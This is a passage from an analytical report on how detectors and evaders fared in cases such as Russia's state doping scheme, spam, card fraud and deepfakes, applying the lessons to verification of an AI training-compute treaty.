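Foreign experts worked in the laboratory during the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, so staff could not simply enter false results. They replaced the urine instead. Testers divide each sample between two bottles, A and B, and keep B sealed in case the athlete disputes the result. The bottles have caps that are meant to show any tampering, but the FSB had learned to remove them. The swap worked like this:

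1. Months earlier, selected athletes had collected their own urine while off drugs. The FSB moved it to a freezer in its building next to the Sochi laboratory.
2. During the Games, the athletes gave samples in the normal way.
3. Laboratory staff passed the bottles through a hole in the wall to a room outside the secure area.
4. An FSB officer took the B bottles away and brought them back open.
5. Staff poured in the clean urine, after adding salt or water to match the density that testers had noted on the athlete's form.
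6. The bottles went back through the hole, ready for analysis in the morning.

The foreign experts could then watch an honest analysis of the wrong urine.

The organisers had developed the scheme over several years, often in response to WADA. McLaren's chronology shows how quickly they adapted:

| What WADA did | What the Russian side did |
|---|---|
| January 2012: required laboratories to enter every result in its database | Entered false negatives |
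| September 2012: asked for both bottles of 67 stored samples | Tampered with ten athletes' A samples but could not open the B bottles; the FSB first managed that in February 2013 |
| January 2014: required laboratories to enter athletes' steroid profiles, part of the biological passport | Falsified profiles or left them out |
| December 2014: announced that it would collect the laboratory's stored samples | Destroyed thousands of samples and swapped others |

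In that last case WADA wrote on 7 December and arrived on the 17th. The laboratory destroyed samples that were more than 90 days old, but it still had 37 that it had falsely reported as negative. Rodchenkov told Nagornykh about the problem, and Nagornykh said he would call in the "magicians". FSB officers visited that night, and by morning the bottles were open. The staff had no time to get clean urine from the right athletes, so they used whatever urine they could find. Ten days' notice was enough for a state with specialists who could open the bottles. A treaty inspectorate that gave notice of its visits could have the same problem.

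Rodchenkov later described all this to McLaren, who had good reason to doubt him, because Rodchenkov had helped to run the scheme and Russian officials accused him of extorting money from athletes. McLaren therefore gave a forensic expert 13 of the seized bottles. Rodchenkov had said that one of them had never been opened, but the expert did not know which. Twelve had scratches inside the cap, and the thirteenth was the one Rodchenkov had named. DNA tests on a batch of 26 samples found mismatches or other inconsistencies in ten.

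The people who swapped samples at Sochi used the athletes' own urine, so DNA tests usually could not detect the swaps. But six samples contained more salt than a healthy person's urine can contain, and two from female ice hockey players contained male DNA.

### How the story came out

The first insiders to go public were Vitaly Stepanov, who had worked at RUSADA, and his wife Yuliya Stepanova, a runner who had doped. Stepanov had been contacting WADA since 2010, when it had little power to investigate. The couple secretly recorded athletes and coaches and took the recordings to the German broadcaster ARD, which showed its documentary in December 2014.

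WADA responded by setting up a commission under its first president, Richard Pound. The commission reported in November 2015 that doping was widespread in Russian athletics. WADA then declared RUSADA non-compliant and suspended the Moscow laboratory. The commission found that FSB officers had taken an interest in the laboratory, but on the evidence it had, it placed the laboratory's staff at the centre of the cover-up. The ministry kept hiding positive tests until August 2015, while the commission was investigating.

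Rodchenkov resigned after the commission's report and left for the United States. In May 2016 he told his story to the New York Times, and he gave McLaren thousands of documents, including the ministry's messages, which showed that the laboratory had been following orders. McLaren thought the organisers had planned to sacrifice the laboratory if anyone discovered the scheme, so that the rest of it would stay hidden, and this might have worked if Rodchenkov had not come forward.

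Russia's Investigative Committee, a police agency that answers to the president, had meanwhile sealed off the stored samples, and McLaren could not get the laboratory's computer records either. In October 2017 another whistleblower, whose identity WADA has protected, gave it a copy of the laboratory's database from 2015. WADA still wanted the original database and the raw measurements. In September 2018 it reinstated RUSADA on condition that Russia hand over authentic data, a decision that many athletes and national agencies opposed. Russia missed the 31 December deadline, and WADA's team copied 24 terabytes of data in January 2019.

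### Comparing the two copies

WADA's investigators compared the leaked database with the one they had copied in Moscow. According to Sports Integrity Initiative's *Moscow LIMS manipulation* (2019), 245 samples had a suspected positive in the leaked copy but not in the Moscow copy. WADA (2019) reported that some positives had vanished in 2016 or 2017, and that someone had deleted more data in the weeks before the handover.

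If two copies differ, though, either could be the forgery. Russia said the leaked one was unreliable. WADA's experts responded by recovering deleted fragments from the disks they had copied in Moscow, and the fragments matched the leaked copy.

The most revealing changes were in the laboratory's internal messages. In the leaked copy, a colleague of Rodchenkov's received a note in July 2013 that read "Tim, we will soon be giving it". In the Moscow copy, the same entry was a long message from that colleague to Rodchenkov about faking positive results so that athletes would pay them. This supported Russia's claim that the two men had run an extortion racket. The forgery left several traces:

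- The laboratory's software numbered messages in the order people sent them. The altered messages were out of order when the experts sorted them by time.
- A deleted log, which the experts recovered, still contained the original wording.
- The new text was too long for the old space in the file, so the software had stored it in two pieces. The experts saw no other message split in this way.

Someone had altered three messages, planted ten and deleted 25, out of more than 11,000.

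The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), the main international court for sports disputes, reviewed this evidence in *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020). On 17 December 2018, for example, the laboratory's system administrator set the database's clock back to 2015, altered files and erased the record of the commands. Someone also filled the disk's empty space with zeros to make deleted files unrecoverable. After more backdating in January, someone mixed up the day and the month while resetting the clock, setting it to August 2019. CAS concluded that the tampering was proven even without the leaked copy.

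The leak was still valuable, because it showed investigators what many of the missing results had been. But evidence that WADA had already published may have helped the forgers decide what to delete. Sports Integrity Initiative describes a series of 55 suspected positives from 2012, when the laboratory was tracking how fast steroids left athletes' bodies. The 38 mentioned in McLaren's published evidence had all disappeared from the Moscow copy, while the other 17 were still there. An inspectorate should secure all related material before it publishes evidence.

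The tampering also partly worked. WADA's investigators judged that it had seriously damaged the cases against 145 of the 298 athletes they had identified as suspicious.

### Sanctions, and the Sochi appeals

By 30 April 2026, WADA's investigation of the laboratory's data, Operation LIMS, had led to 302 sanctions against 291 Russian athletes in 22 sports. Nair reports in *Doping-Russian doping investigation hits milestone with over 300 sanctions, says WADA* (2026) that four more cases were awaiting a final decision. McLaren had linked over 1,000 athletes to the scheme and sent evidence on 695 Russians to sports federations. The number of athletes sanctioned is equal to about 42% of 695, but evidence that an athlete benefited from a cover-up does not always prove that they doped.

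The process was also very slow. The final decisions in athletics came in November 2025, more than 13 years after the London Olympics. The runner Tatyana Tomashova finished fourth in the women's 1500 metres in London and moved up to silver in 2018, after two rivals lost their medals for doping. She then lost the silver for the same reason. According to the Athletics Integrity Unit's *Howman* (2026), the cases in athletics changed results as far back as 2005. By the time they were sanctioned, most of these athletes had already benefited from their medals.

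The Sochi cases went worse. The IOC punished 43 athletes, and all but one appealed, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). CAS (2018) decided 39 of the appeals. It cleared 28 athletes for lack of evidence and restored their results, and it reduced the other 11 athletes' lifetime Olympic bans to a ban from the 2018 Games. The judges held that the existence of a general sample-swapping scheme did not prove that any particular athlete took part. The IOC could show that the bobsledder Alexander Zubkov's samples contained his own urine and an impossible amount of salt. It had only circumstantial evidence against the skier Alexander Legkov, who kept his gold medal.

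This is partly a result of punishing individuals. An AI inspectorate would need to prove only that the state broke the treaty, not which engineers knew about it.

### What the penalties cost Russia

WADA could not punish Russia's agency for the original scheme at all, because it had no proper legal basis for such penalties before April 2018. Its case in 2020 concerned only the altered data. It asked for four years of penalties and got two, as WADA (2021) explains:

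- Russia could not host or bid for Olympic Games or world championships, and its officials could not attend them.
- Its flag and anthem were absent, but uniforms could carry the national colours. They could even have the word "Russia" on them if "Neutral Athlete" was equally prominent.
- RUSADA owed a fine of at most $100,000, $1.27 million for WADA's investigation, 400,000 Swiss francs towards its legal costs and 80% of the costs of the arbitration.

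Russian athletes could still compete. CAS rejected WADA's request to make them prove that they had nothing to do with the altered data. At the Tokyo Olympics in 2021, they won 71 medals under the initials of Russia's Olympic committee.

Other bodies had been harsher. The governing body of athletics kept Russia's federation suspended from 2015 to 2023, and Russia had only one athlete in the track and field events at the 2016 Olympics. The IOC also charged Russia's Olympic committee $15 million in 2017, a small sum for a government that spent about $50 billion on the Sochi Games by common estimates. Loss of prestige probably hurt more, although it is hard to separate from the sporting isolation that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. RUSADA was still non-compliant in spring 2026, according to Swimming World's *Seven Russian Swimmers Among 300 Sanctioned from WADA Operation LIMS*.

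Officials had little to fear personally. Russia dismissed Nagornykh and two others after McLaren's first report, but the sports minister, Vitaly Mutko, became deputy prime minister even though McLaren linked him to an order to hide a footballer's positive test.

Russia has denied that the state organised any of this. In the data case, its side argued that the system administrator's deletions were routine maintenance. The administrator admitted backdating the system and deleting log entries, but did not appear for cross-examination, reportedly because of pneumonia. RUSADA also argued that it could not be responsible for a laboratory it didn't control. CAS replied that the rules would be "toothless" if a national agency could escape them by blaming its government. RUSADA (2021) called the findings on the data one-sided but did not appeal. Its former director had taken a different view in September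 2019, writing in a letter that "we were betrayed" by the people responsible for ending the crisis.

### A syringe and eleven teammates

Insiders also exposed the two best-known American doping scandals. In June 2003 a coach anonymously sent the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) a used syringe that he said contained a steroid from BALCO, a Californian company that supplied top athletes. Chemists had designed the steroid, THG, to evade existing tests. A laboratory in Los Angeles identified it from the residue and developed a test within months. The laboratory then retested stored samples from that summer's US athletics championships, and four athletes tested positive. The coach, Trevor Graham, was a rival of BALCO's founder and had doped his own athletes, which shows that an informant can be useful without having good motives.

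An evader can keep changing a drug's molecule until the tests miss it, but this stops working once somebody hands over a sample. BALCO is therefore a poor example of insiders outperforming tests, because the tip led to a test that caught people the tip had not named.

The cyclist Lance Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times from 1999 to 2005 and often said he had passed hundreds of drug tests. But he tested positive for a corticosteroid in 1999, and the authorities accepted a prescription that a witness later said was backdated. In 2005 a French newspaper reported that researchers had found EPO in his stored samples from 1999, a year when no test for it existed. Neither episode led to a ban.

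Lance Armstrong's former teammate Floyd Landis accused him of doping in 2010, and USADA banned Armstrong for life in 2012. USADA had payment records and suspicious blood values, but its case rested mainly on testimony from 26 witnesses, including 11 former teammates. Armstrong confessed in January 2013. Landis had sued under a law that rewards people who report fraud against the US government, which applied because the Postal Service had sponsored the team. He received $1.1 million in 2018.

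The two American cases had an advantage over the Russian one because USADA could use evidence that federal agents had collected from BALCO, and Armstrong's teammates could testify without leaving the country. The Stepanovs and Rodchenkov had to flee Russia, and people who wanted to reveal a state's hidden data centre would probably have to flee too.

### Do insiders matter more than tests?

Tests alone have caught many famous athletes. The sprinter Ben Johnson lost his 1988 Olympic title three days after the final because of a urine test. The IOC's retests of stored samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics caught well over 100 athletes, mostly without a witness. Tests had also begun to threaten the Russian programme before anyone went public. McLaren notes that the coaches' older doping methods had started to show up in athletes' biological passports, and that corrupt officials in Russia and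 at the international athletics federation slowed the cases.

Figures from the International Testing Agency (ITA) give some idea of the everyday balance between testing and reports. In 2024 the agency collected over 44,400 samples and handled 532 possible violations, of which 232 led to sanctions (ITA, 2025). It also received 1,042 tips and other reports, more than twice as many as the year before. These led to 237 enquiries and 38 investigations.

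The ITA doesn't say how many sanctions began with a tip. If each of the 38 investigations had led to one sanction, they would account for 16% of the 232 sanctions from its 2024 cases, and tests and missed tests would account for most of the rest. But tips also help the ITA decide whom to test, and one investigation can expose many athletes. Operation LIMS produced 302 sanctions, more than all the ITA's 2024 cases, though over several years.

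Insiders usually matter more than tests in exposing organised doping programmes, but not in catching ordinary doping. An honest laboratory can catch an athlete who mistimes their doping. It can do little about athletes whose government screens them before they travel, and a dishonest laboratory deliberately lets them pass. In the Russian case, insiders supplied the recordings, the ministry's orders and the first copy of the database. Investigators then needed physical evidence to confirm the insiders' accounts, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned sanctions against Sochi athletes where that evidence was too weak.

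As with corporate frauds, there is also a selection problem, because state programmes that no insider exposed are missing from the record. East Germany ran a doping programme in the 1970s and 1980s and also screened its athletes before they went abroad. The sprinter Renate Neufeld defected in the late 1970s and brought some of the pills with her, but no international body had the power or the will to follow up, and the programme continued for another decade. Most of the details emerged from state files after the Berlin Wall fell.

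### Taking tests away from the host country

In June 2026 a WADA working group recommended that an independent body replace the host country's anti-doping agency in planning the tests at major events, choosing which athletes to test and managing the results, as already happens at the Olympics. The national agency could still help with logistics, education and contacts with the police, according to Xinhua's *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events* (2026). Sport Resolutions reports that the plan covers world championships and continental competitions as well as the Olympics and Paralympics.

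WADA (2024) proposed the working group because athletes saw a conflict of interest when national agencies supervised their own athletes. A dispute over Chinese swimmers, not the Russian case, prompted the proposal. The swimmers had tested positive in 2021, and their national agency had cleared them, blaming contaminated food.

The United States objected strongly. Travis Tygart, who runs USADA, argued in *Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart on WADA Leaders’ Intent* that the plan would push independent agencies aside and give control back to sport. International federations also have reasons to avoid scandals, as the corrupt athletics officials in the Russian case showed. The dispute had other causes too. KSL's *US drug czar blasts WADA, saying proposed changes could undermine clean sport* reports that WADA had left the United States out of the meeting because the country had not paid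 its dues.

An independent planner would make it harder for a host to spare its own athletes from testing, but it would not have prevented the sample swaps at Sochi, where the host's security service controlled the building next door. The plan for major events also doesn't cover routine domestic testing, where the Moscow laboratory concealed hundreds of positive results.

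## What decided each contest

Mail providers stop nearly all spam, but accounting frauds and organised doping have often lasted for years. The table compares the seven contests on eight features that might explain such differences, then shows which side did better on each of the four measures of winning. "Split" means the result depends on the kind of evader or violation.

| | Malware | Spam | Card fraud | Company accounts | Deepfakes | Blood doping | Russian programme |
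|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evader's test access | Good: private scanners | Partial: own mailboxes | Partial: declined payments | Good: auditors' yearly requests | Good: free detectors | Partial: own blood values | Complete: ran the laboratory |
| Attempts needed | Many for criminals, few for spies | Millions per sale | Many small payments | One fraud, kept up for years | Perhaps one | Regular doses | Hundreds of hidden positives |
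| Feedback to the detector | Quick for mass attacks, slow for spying | Hours | Days or weeks; years for some scams | Years, if ever | Patchy | Rare | None for years |
| Chokepoint | Testing services, but replaceable | A few banks | Card networks | None found | None for open models | None found | One laboratory, run by the state |
| Room for displacement | Large: phone calls, edge devices | Large: texts, messaging apps | Large: online shops, then scams | Some: estimated values | Large: new generators | Some: smaller doses | Some: new ways to tamper |
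| Insiders | Few | Some: salespeople | Few | Many: finance staff | Often none | Few: coaches, teammates | Many: laboratory, ministry, FSB |
| Who controls the evidence | Victim, but intruders hide traces | Mail provider | Banks | Company | Forger, except for the file itself | Testers, once they have a sample | The state |
| Cost of a miss | Trivial to severe | Usually seconds | About £130 a card | Up to billions | Trivial to $25 million | A race result | Medals at several Games |
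| Ahead on share caught | Split | Detectors | Detectors | Evaders | Split | Evaders | Evaders |
| Ahead on harm | Evaders | Detectors | Split | Evaders | Unknown | Split | Evaders |
| Ahead on burden | Split | Detectors | Split | Unknown | Evaders | Detectors, modestly | Split |
| Ahead on time to discovery | Split | Detectors | Split | Evaders | Unknown | Evaders | Evaders |

Spam is the only contest in which detectors lead on all four measures, and only if we ignore the scams that moved from email to other channels. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists a similar range of measures for cyber conflict, from damage to inconvenience, and suggests that an overall verdict for either side would not be very useful.

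### Control of the evidence

Control of the evidence seems to have mattered most. Card networks and auditors both look for false claims about money. But the networks see each payment as it happens, while an auditor mostly sees what the company has recorded. An auditor who asks a bank directly for a balance briefly gets the kind of evidence that card networks always have. Once EY heard from the head offices of the two Philippine banks, Wirecard collapsed within weeks.

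The Moscow laboratory's case comes closest to a controlled experiment. Its staff ran the same first tests on Russians and foreigners, so the accuracy of the tests can't explain which athletes escaped being reported. After those tests, the sports ministry had the laboratory report most of the foreigners who tested positive but protected many Russian medal contenders.

Ordinary blood doping fits this explanation worst. Testers seal the samples and send them to an independent laboratory, yet surveys suggest the tests miss most dopers. Athletes choose how much to dope and when, so the sample often contains nothing to find.

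### The number of attempts

The second factor is the number of attempts, along with how much the evader loses when one fails. Spam filters and deepfake detectors both use machine learning, but spammers need to get far more past them than forgers do. The spammers behind the Storm botnet's pharmacy campaign needed millions of messages for each sale. If filters had halved the share of messages that reached readers, the spammers would have had to send twice as many to make the same sales. A forger may need to fool only one finance worker. A forger with ten independent tries against a detector that catches 90% of fakes has a 65% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

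An attacker who loses nothing by failing can keep trying until one attempt succeeds, while defenders must stop every attempt. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) describes this familiar imbalance and expects AI agents to make it worse in many cases. The imbalance is reversed for someone keeping a secret, who must avoid detection every time. A hidden programme with a 5% chance of exposure each month has only a 29% chance of lasting two years. Russian officials had to keep their doping scheme secret every day from at least 2011, and it was eventually exposed.

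Malware fits worst. Criminals who spread it also need many attempts, and antivirus software stops most of those attempts. The criminals still do great harm, because one ransom can pay for thousands of failures.

### Feedback to the detector

The third factor is how quickly defenders get feedback. British banks provide the best comparison because the same institutions fight two kinds of fraud. Cardholders report payments they don't recognise much sooner than victims report investment scams, and between 2020 and 2025 losses from unauthorised fraud fell while losses from scams rose. The speed of feedback isn't the only difference, though, because password checks help against unauthorised fraud but not against scams.

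A detector needs less feedback if it learns what normal activity looks like rather than what past violations looked like. *Whetstones* (2026) describes a contest in which both the malware and the detector adapted. The detection rate stayed at about 93% because the detector had learned the pattern of harmless behaviour. This was a single research system, and the malware did get past one of its checks by spacing out its activity irregularly. The blood passport relies on the same principle, and athletes responded by taking doses small enough to look normal.

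Deepfakes fit this pattern least well. BitMind's detector is exposed to new generators within hours, but at a low false alarm rate it missed most of the fake videos in a 2024 collection.

### Displacement and chokepoints

Displacement ranks fourth, and chokepoints matter mainly because they limit it. Spammers replaced their hosting companies faster each time, but they had trouble replacing their banks. The banks were a chokepoint only for spam that sold something, since a message that spreads malware, for example, needs no merchant account. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) pointed out that a significant portion of spam didn't directly sell goods.

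Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models a defender who has to protect many routes at once. If a warning on one route carries over fully to detection on all the others, the attacker gains nothing from having more routes. If warnings don't carry over and the defender's effort is spread ever more thinly, the protection on each route falls towards zero. This is only theory, but it matches two of the cases. A mail provider can use reports from a few hundred mailboxes to protect millions. A bank can't see the phone call in which a scammer coaches its customer, and the phone company can't see the payment. Bono expects defenders to share too few warnings because much of the benefit goes to others.

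American card fraud fits the displacement argument worst, because online fraud didn't surge after the switch to chips in 2015. Russian doping fits the chokepoint argument worst. All of Russia's accredited testing went through one laboratory, which should have made monitoring easy, but a chokepoint helps whoever controls it, and the state ran the laboratory.

### Insiders, test access and the cost of a miss

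Insiders were decisive against Russia's doping programme and important in exposing Wirecard, but they had little effect on the other outcomes, so they rank fifth overall. They would rank much higher if the list covered only contests against large organisations. The Russian programme needed chemists, coaches, officials and secret service officers, while athletes who take small doses alone have few people who could report them. Company accounts fit this pattern least well, because finance staff often know about a fraud, but employees seem to expose only a small share of frauds at large American companies.

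The sixth factor is whether evaders can test their work against the detector. This access clearly helps malware authors, who pay for it. Deepfakes fit this factor worst, because a new image generator can defeat detectors that its developers never tried. The Moscow laboratory had complete access, but that didn't protect athletes from later retests of stored samples.

The cost of a miss comes last because it affects what counts as winning more than who wins. British banks can absorb the unauthorised fraud they miss. They fully refund victims in more than 98% of cases, according to UK Finance research cited by FF News. A high cost makes a detector try harder only if the detector has to pay it. For example, the British rules that made banks refund scam victims seem to have helped. Company accounts fit this factor worst, since a missed fraud can cost billions but shareholders bear most of the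 loss rather than auditors.

### AI on both sides

AI helped evaders most where the detector judges content that AI can produce. Even the best free video detector did poorly on fakes from 2024, and extra training only partly solved the problem.

Evaders gained less where detectors checked something that AI can't supply. A chatbot can write a flawless imitation of a bank's email, but it can't sign the email with the bank's secret key. Phishing emails accounted for a smaller share of intrusions as chatbots spread, although attackers may have found easier methods. Palo Alto Networks concluded that monitoring behaviour still catches AI-related malware.

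AI has also made attackers faster, which mainly endangers owners who are slow to install fixes. AI's role in the growth of investment and romance scams is unclear. Accounting fraud and doping offer almost no evidence about AI's effect, because the Enron and Wirecard frauds and the Russian doping scheme all ended before criminals had today's AI, and anti-doping agencies have only recently begun to use it.

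The most important change would be an end to spammers' need for volume, but the phishing figures show no sign of it so far.

### What happens when both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) conclude in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts, in some contests the attackers benefit at first and the defenders later. Their main example from computing is the search for software flaws.

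Suppose that a program has *N* flaws and that each side finds *x* of them at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, and the chance of that is (*N* − *x*)/*N*. The attacker can therefore expect to have

*x* × (*N* − *x*) / *N*

usable flaws. With ten flaws in the program:

- If each side finds 1, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average.
- If each side finds 5, the attacker has 2.5.
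- If each side finds 9, the attacker has 0.9.
- If each side finds all 10, the attacker has none.

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more to use. Eventually the defender has found nearly everything. Four conditions are together enough to produce this pattern:

- A full defence of any one point stops attacks there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully defend every point.
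- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can exploit a gap.
- One gap is enough for the attack to achieve something, and without gaps it fails.

Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the second condition, because interceptors would get in one another's way before they could form a barrier. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its missile, then on average 2 missiles get through when 10 face 10 interceptors, and 20 get through when 100 face 100, so growth on both sides helps only the attacker.

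Shop payments in Britain fit the later, defensive stage well. Chips eventually protected nearly every shop terminal, and losses to counterfeit cards fell steeply. Email also fits, at least at the big providers. But in both cases the defenders had protected one channel, and criminals could use others. Deepfakes fail the second condition because each new generator creates a new gap in detection. Microdosing fails the first because even a well-timed blood test can miss a small dose. In the Russian doping case, WADA kept adding checks, and the state found a way round each one until insiders came forward.

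The most direct evidence comes from software flaws. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was far better at finding flaws than any public one. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares these firms with technology firms, mainly Chinese, that couldn't get the model. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. Before the launch, attackers had exploited 1.4% of these firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After it, this share fell by about two-thirds relative to the comparison firms.

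The number of exploited flaws didn't change, however. If firms disclose 2,500 flaws instead of 1,000 and attackers exploit 14 either way, the exploited share drops from 1.4% to about 0.6%. Mosk thinks the firms found flaws that attackers had not yet discovered. This helps defenders if attackers would have found those flaws later. But if attackers would never have found most of them, the firms were still in the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where the two sides' discoveries seldom overlap. The study also can't test equal growth, because only the defenders got the new model. It did find an unexpected kind of displacement, in which outside researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, began to search other companies' software instead.

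*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes the more practical objection that the argument is relevant only if companies invest in defence. In 2008, for example, many small mail domains seemed to have no effective filter. The model also covers a single round with no new flaws, while programmers add flaws with every update. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspected that more rounds would not usually change the basic pattern, but had not explored this in depth.

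### Weaknesses of the comparison

Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of eight features. Even if each feature were either present or absent, there would be 256 possible combinations. The cases also overlap, since criminals use the same botnets for malware and spam, and the two doping cases share a regulator and some athletes.

The features also tend to occur together. In spam and card fraud, the detectors hold the evidence, the evaders need many attempts and feedback is mostly quick. In company accounts, all three are reversed. Any one of these features could explain the difference in outcomes, so comparisons within one institution, like the Moscow laboratory's treatment of Russians and foreigners, are better evidence than comparisons between cases.

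In most of the contests, nobody knows how many violations went undetected. Researchers have independent estimates for accounting fraud and doping, and both suggest that detectors miss far more than they catch. There is no comparable estimate for malware or for deepfakes in circulation, so the table may overstate the detectors' success there. The detected cases may also differ from the undetected ones. Dyck and colleagues use estimates that an exposed fraud costs 25% of a company's share value and a hidden one 11%. Exposure itself drives down the share price, so this gap doesn't prove that investigators catch the worst frauds.

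Selection bias is the most serious weakness in this evidence. People study Wirecard, Enron and the Russian programme because somebody exposed them. If insiders exposed two of ten state doping programmes, tests exposed one and nobody exposed the other seven, insiders would get credit for two-thirds of the known cases but would have exposed only a fifth of the total. Undetected violations therefore make detectors look better than they are. Deterrence has the opposite effect, because an athlete who stays clean for fear of the passport never becomes a case. The ranking of insiders is the least certain for this reason, since the Russian programme might never have become known without one.

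## How much error a treaty can tolerate

A bank can absorb the card fraud it misses and refund its customers, but a single missed violation of an AI treaty could be decisive. If a state secretly trains a model that gives it a lasting advantage, the other states can't be compensated. One false alarm could also end the agreement, because a wrongly accused state may leave, and its rivals may believe the accusation and start cheating too.

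No inspectorate can completely avoid both missed violations and false alarms, so the states that sign have to decide how much of each they will accept. Nuclear inspectors have used explicit numbers for decades.

### The nuclear standards

Almost every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to build any. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that these states keep their uranium and plutonium in peaceful use. It measures this material in significant quantities, each roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. It also estimates the conversion time, or how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts if it had everything else ready. The quantities and conversion times in the table come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary, and the detection goals come from the 2001 edition.

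| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

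The IAEA's detection goals roughly follow the time needed to convert nuclear material into weapon parts, but a state that took plutonium metal could finish the parts weeks before the one-month goal had passed. The IAEA could also allow itself more time in states where it had concluded that there was no hidden nuclear activity.

In 2001 the IAEA designed its checks of nuclear accounts to have a detection probability of either 90% ("high") or 20% ("low"), and usually a false alarm probability of 5% or less. These figures are targets and don't measure how many diversions inspectors caught.

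The targets can conflict. At a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel, the IAEA expects the books to balance only to within about 1% (one standard deviation), because nobody can measure the material perfectly. Suppose that such a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium between two stocktakings, and that the errors follow a normal distribution:

- The standard deviation is 8 kg, which is a whole significant quantity.
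- To keep false alarms to 5%, inspectors have to ignore any shortfall below about 13 kg.
- If the state takes 8 kg, the measured shortfall will exceed 13 kg only 26% of the time.
- Inspectors would have a 90% chance of noticing only if the state took about 23 kg.

The same measurements would meet both targets only if a plant handled no more than about 270 kg. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras. AI chips are easier to account for in one respect, because inspectors can count them one by one. The IAEA expects counts of individual items, such as fuel assemblies, to be exact.

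### A significant quantity of chips

The same reasoning applies to the draft treaty described at the start, which bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The table shows how long a hidden stock of H100s would need for a run at the limit and for one a hundred times larger, if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training and any number of chips can work together without loss.

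| Hidden H100s | Run of 10²⁴ FLOP | Run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 1 month |

The draft's limit of 16 unmonitored H100s is in effect a significant quantity, and a cautious one. How soon inspectors must find a larger stock depends on which training run is dangerous. If a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is dangerous, they have to find 10,000 hidden chips before it starts, because they would be unlikely to find them in the three days it would take. If only the larger run is dangerous, they have most of a year to find them.

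### False alarms at 200 sites

An inspectorate that watches many sites will raise false alarms even if each site rarely causes one. With 200 honest sites and a 1% false alarm rate per site each year, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

At 5% per site, the inspectorate would raise ten false alarms in an average year. It can survive this if alarms lead to private questions rather than public accusations. If those questions clear 95% of the false alarms in the 1% case, the chance of a false accusation is about 10% in any one year but 63% over ten years, so a treaty that lasts will probably have to survive one.

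Clearing a state of a false accusation may not undo the harm. In the early 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of involvement in chemical warfare in Southeast Asia, partly because of a "yellow rain" that many scientists now think was bee droppings. *The politics of verification*, written at the time by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argues that even conclusive proof of a natural cause would not have repaired all the political damage.

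Monitoring can also create distrust even when it raises no false alarms. SIPRI describes an experiment in which student supervisors could watch one worker closely but not another. Both workers produced the same amount, yet the supervisors nearly always trusted the unwatched one more. They had reason to suspect that the watched worker worked only because someone was watching.

### Several years to catch one cheat

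Time helps the inspectorate if a violation continues. With a 30% chance of catching a cheat each year and independent chances, the probability of catching it within three years is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

But the years are often not independent. Suppose half of all cheats hide in ways that inspectors can't detect, and inspectors have a 60% chance each year of catching each of the others. The overall chance of catching a cheat in the first year is still 30%, but after three years it is only 47%, and it never exceeds 50%. In the extreme case, where inspectors catch 30% of cheats at once and can never detect the rest, the chance is still 30% after three years. Nuclear inspectors long had this kind of blind spot because they concentrated on declared facilities and missed hidden ones.

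Even with a 66% chance of detection over three years, inspectors may also detect a violation too late. If the chance of detection is spread evenly over time, a 30% yearly chance gives inspectors only an 11% chance of noticing a four-month training run before it ends. If they can also detect the two years of construction before the run, the chance rises to 56%. Inspectors therefore have more time to catch a violation if they look for construction and chip purchases instead of waiting for the run.

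### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

The IAEA mostly checks that civilian nuclear programmes are civilian. In arms control, rivals check whether each other's weapons stay within agreed limits, which is closer to what the United States and China would do under an AI treaty. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) notes that AI researchers often switch freely between these two models of verification.

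American governments have argued for decades about how good arms control verification has to be. In the 1970s the official test was whether verification was "adequate". The Reagan administration replaced this with a stricter test, that it be "effective", and emphasized inspections inside the other country more, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*. Paul Nitze, who negotiated on medium-range missiles in the 1980s, defined effective verification as the ability to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit of it (quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*).

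Many supporters of the older test would also have accepted Nitze's wording, because the disagreement was mainly about what counts as significant. SIPRI links "adequate" to the belief that a small change in the balance means little when both sides are heavily armed, and "effective" to the belief that even a slight superiority, or the appearance of one, is worth having. Two officials could therefore agree on what a satellite could see and still disagree on whether that was enough to verify a treaty.

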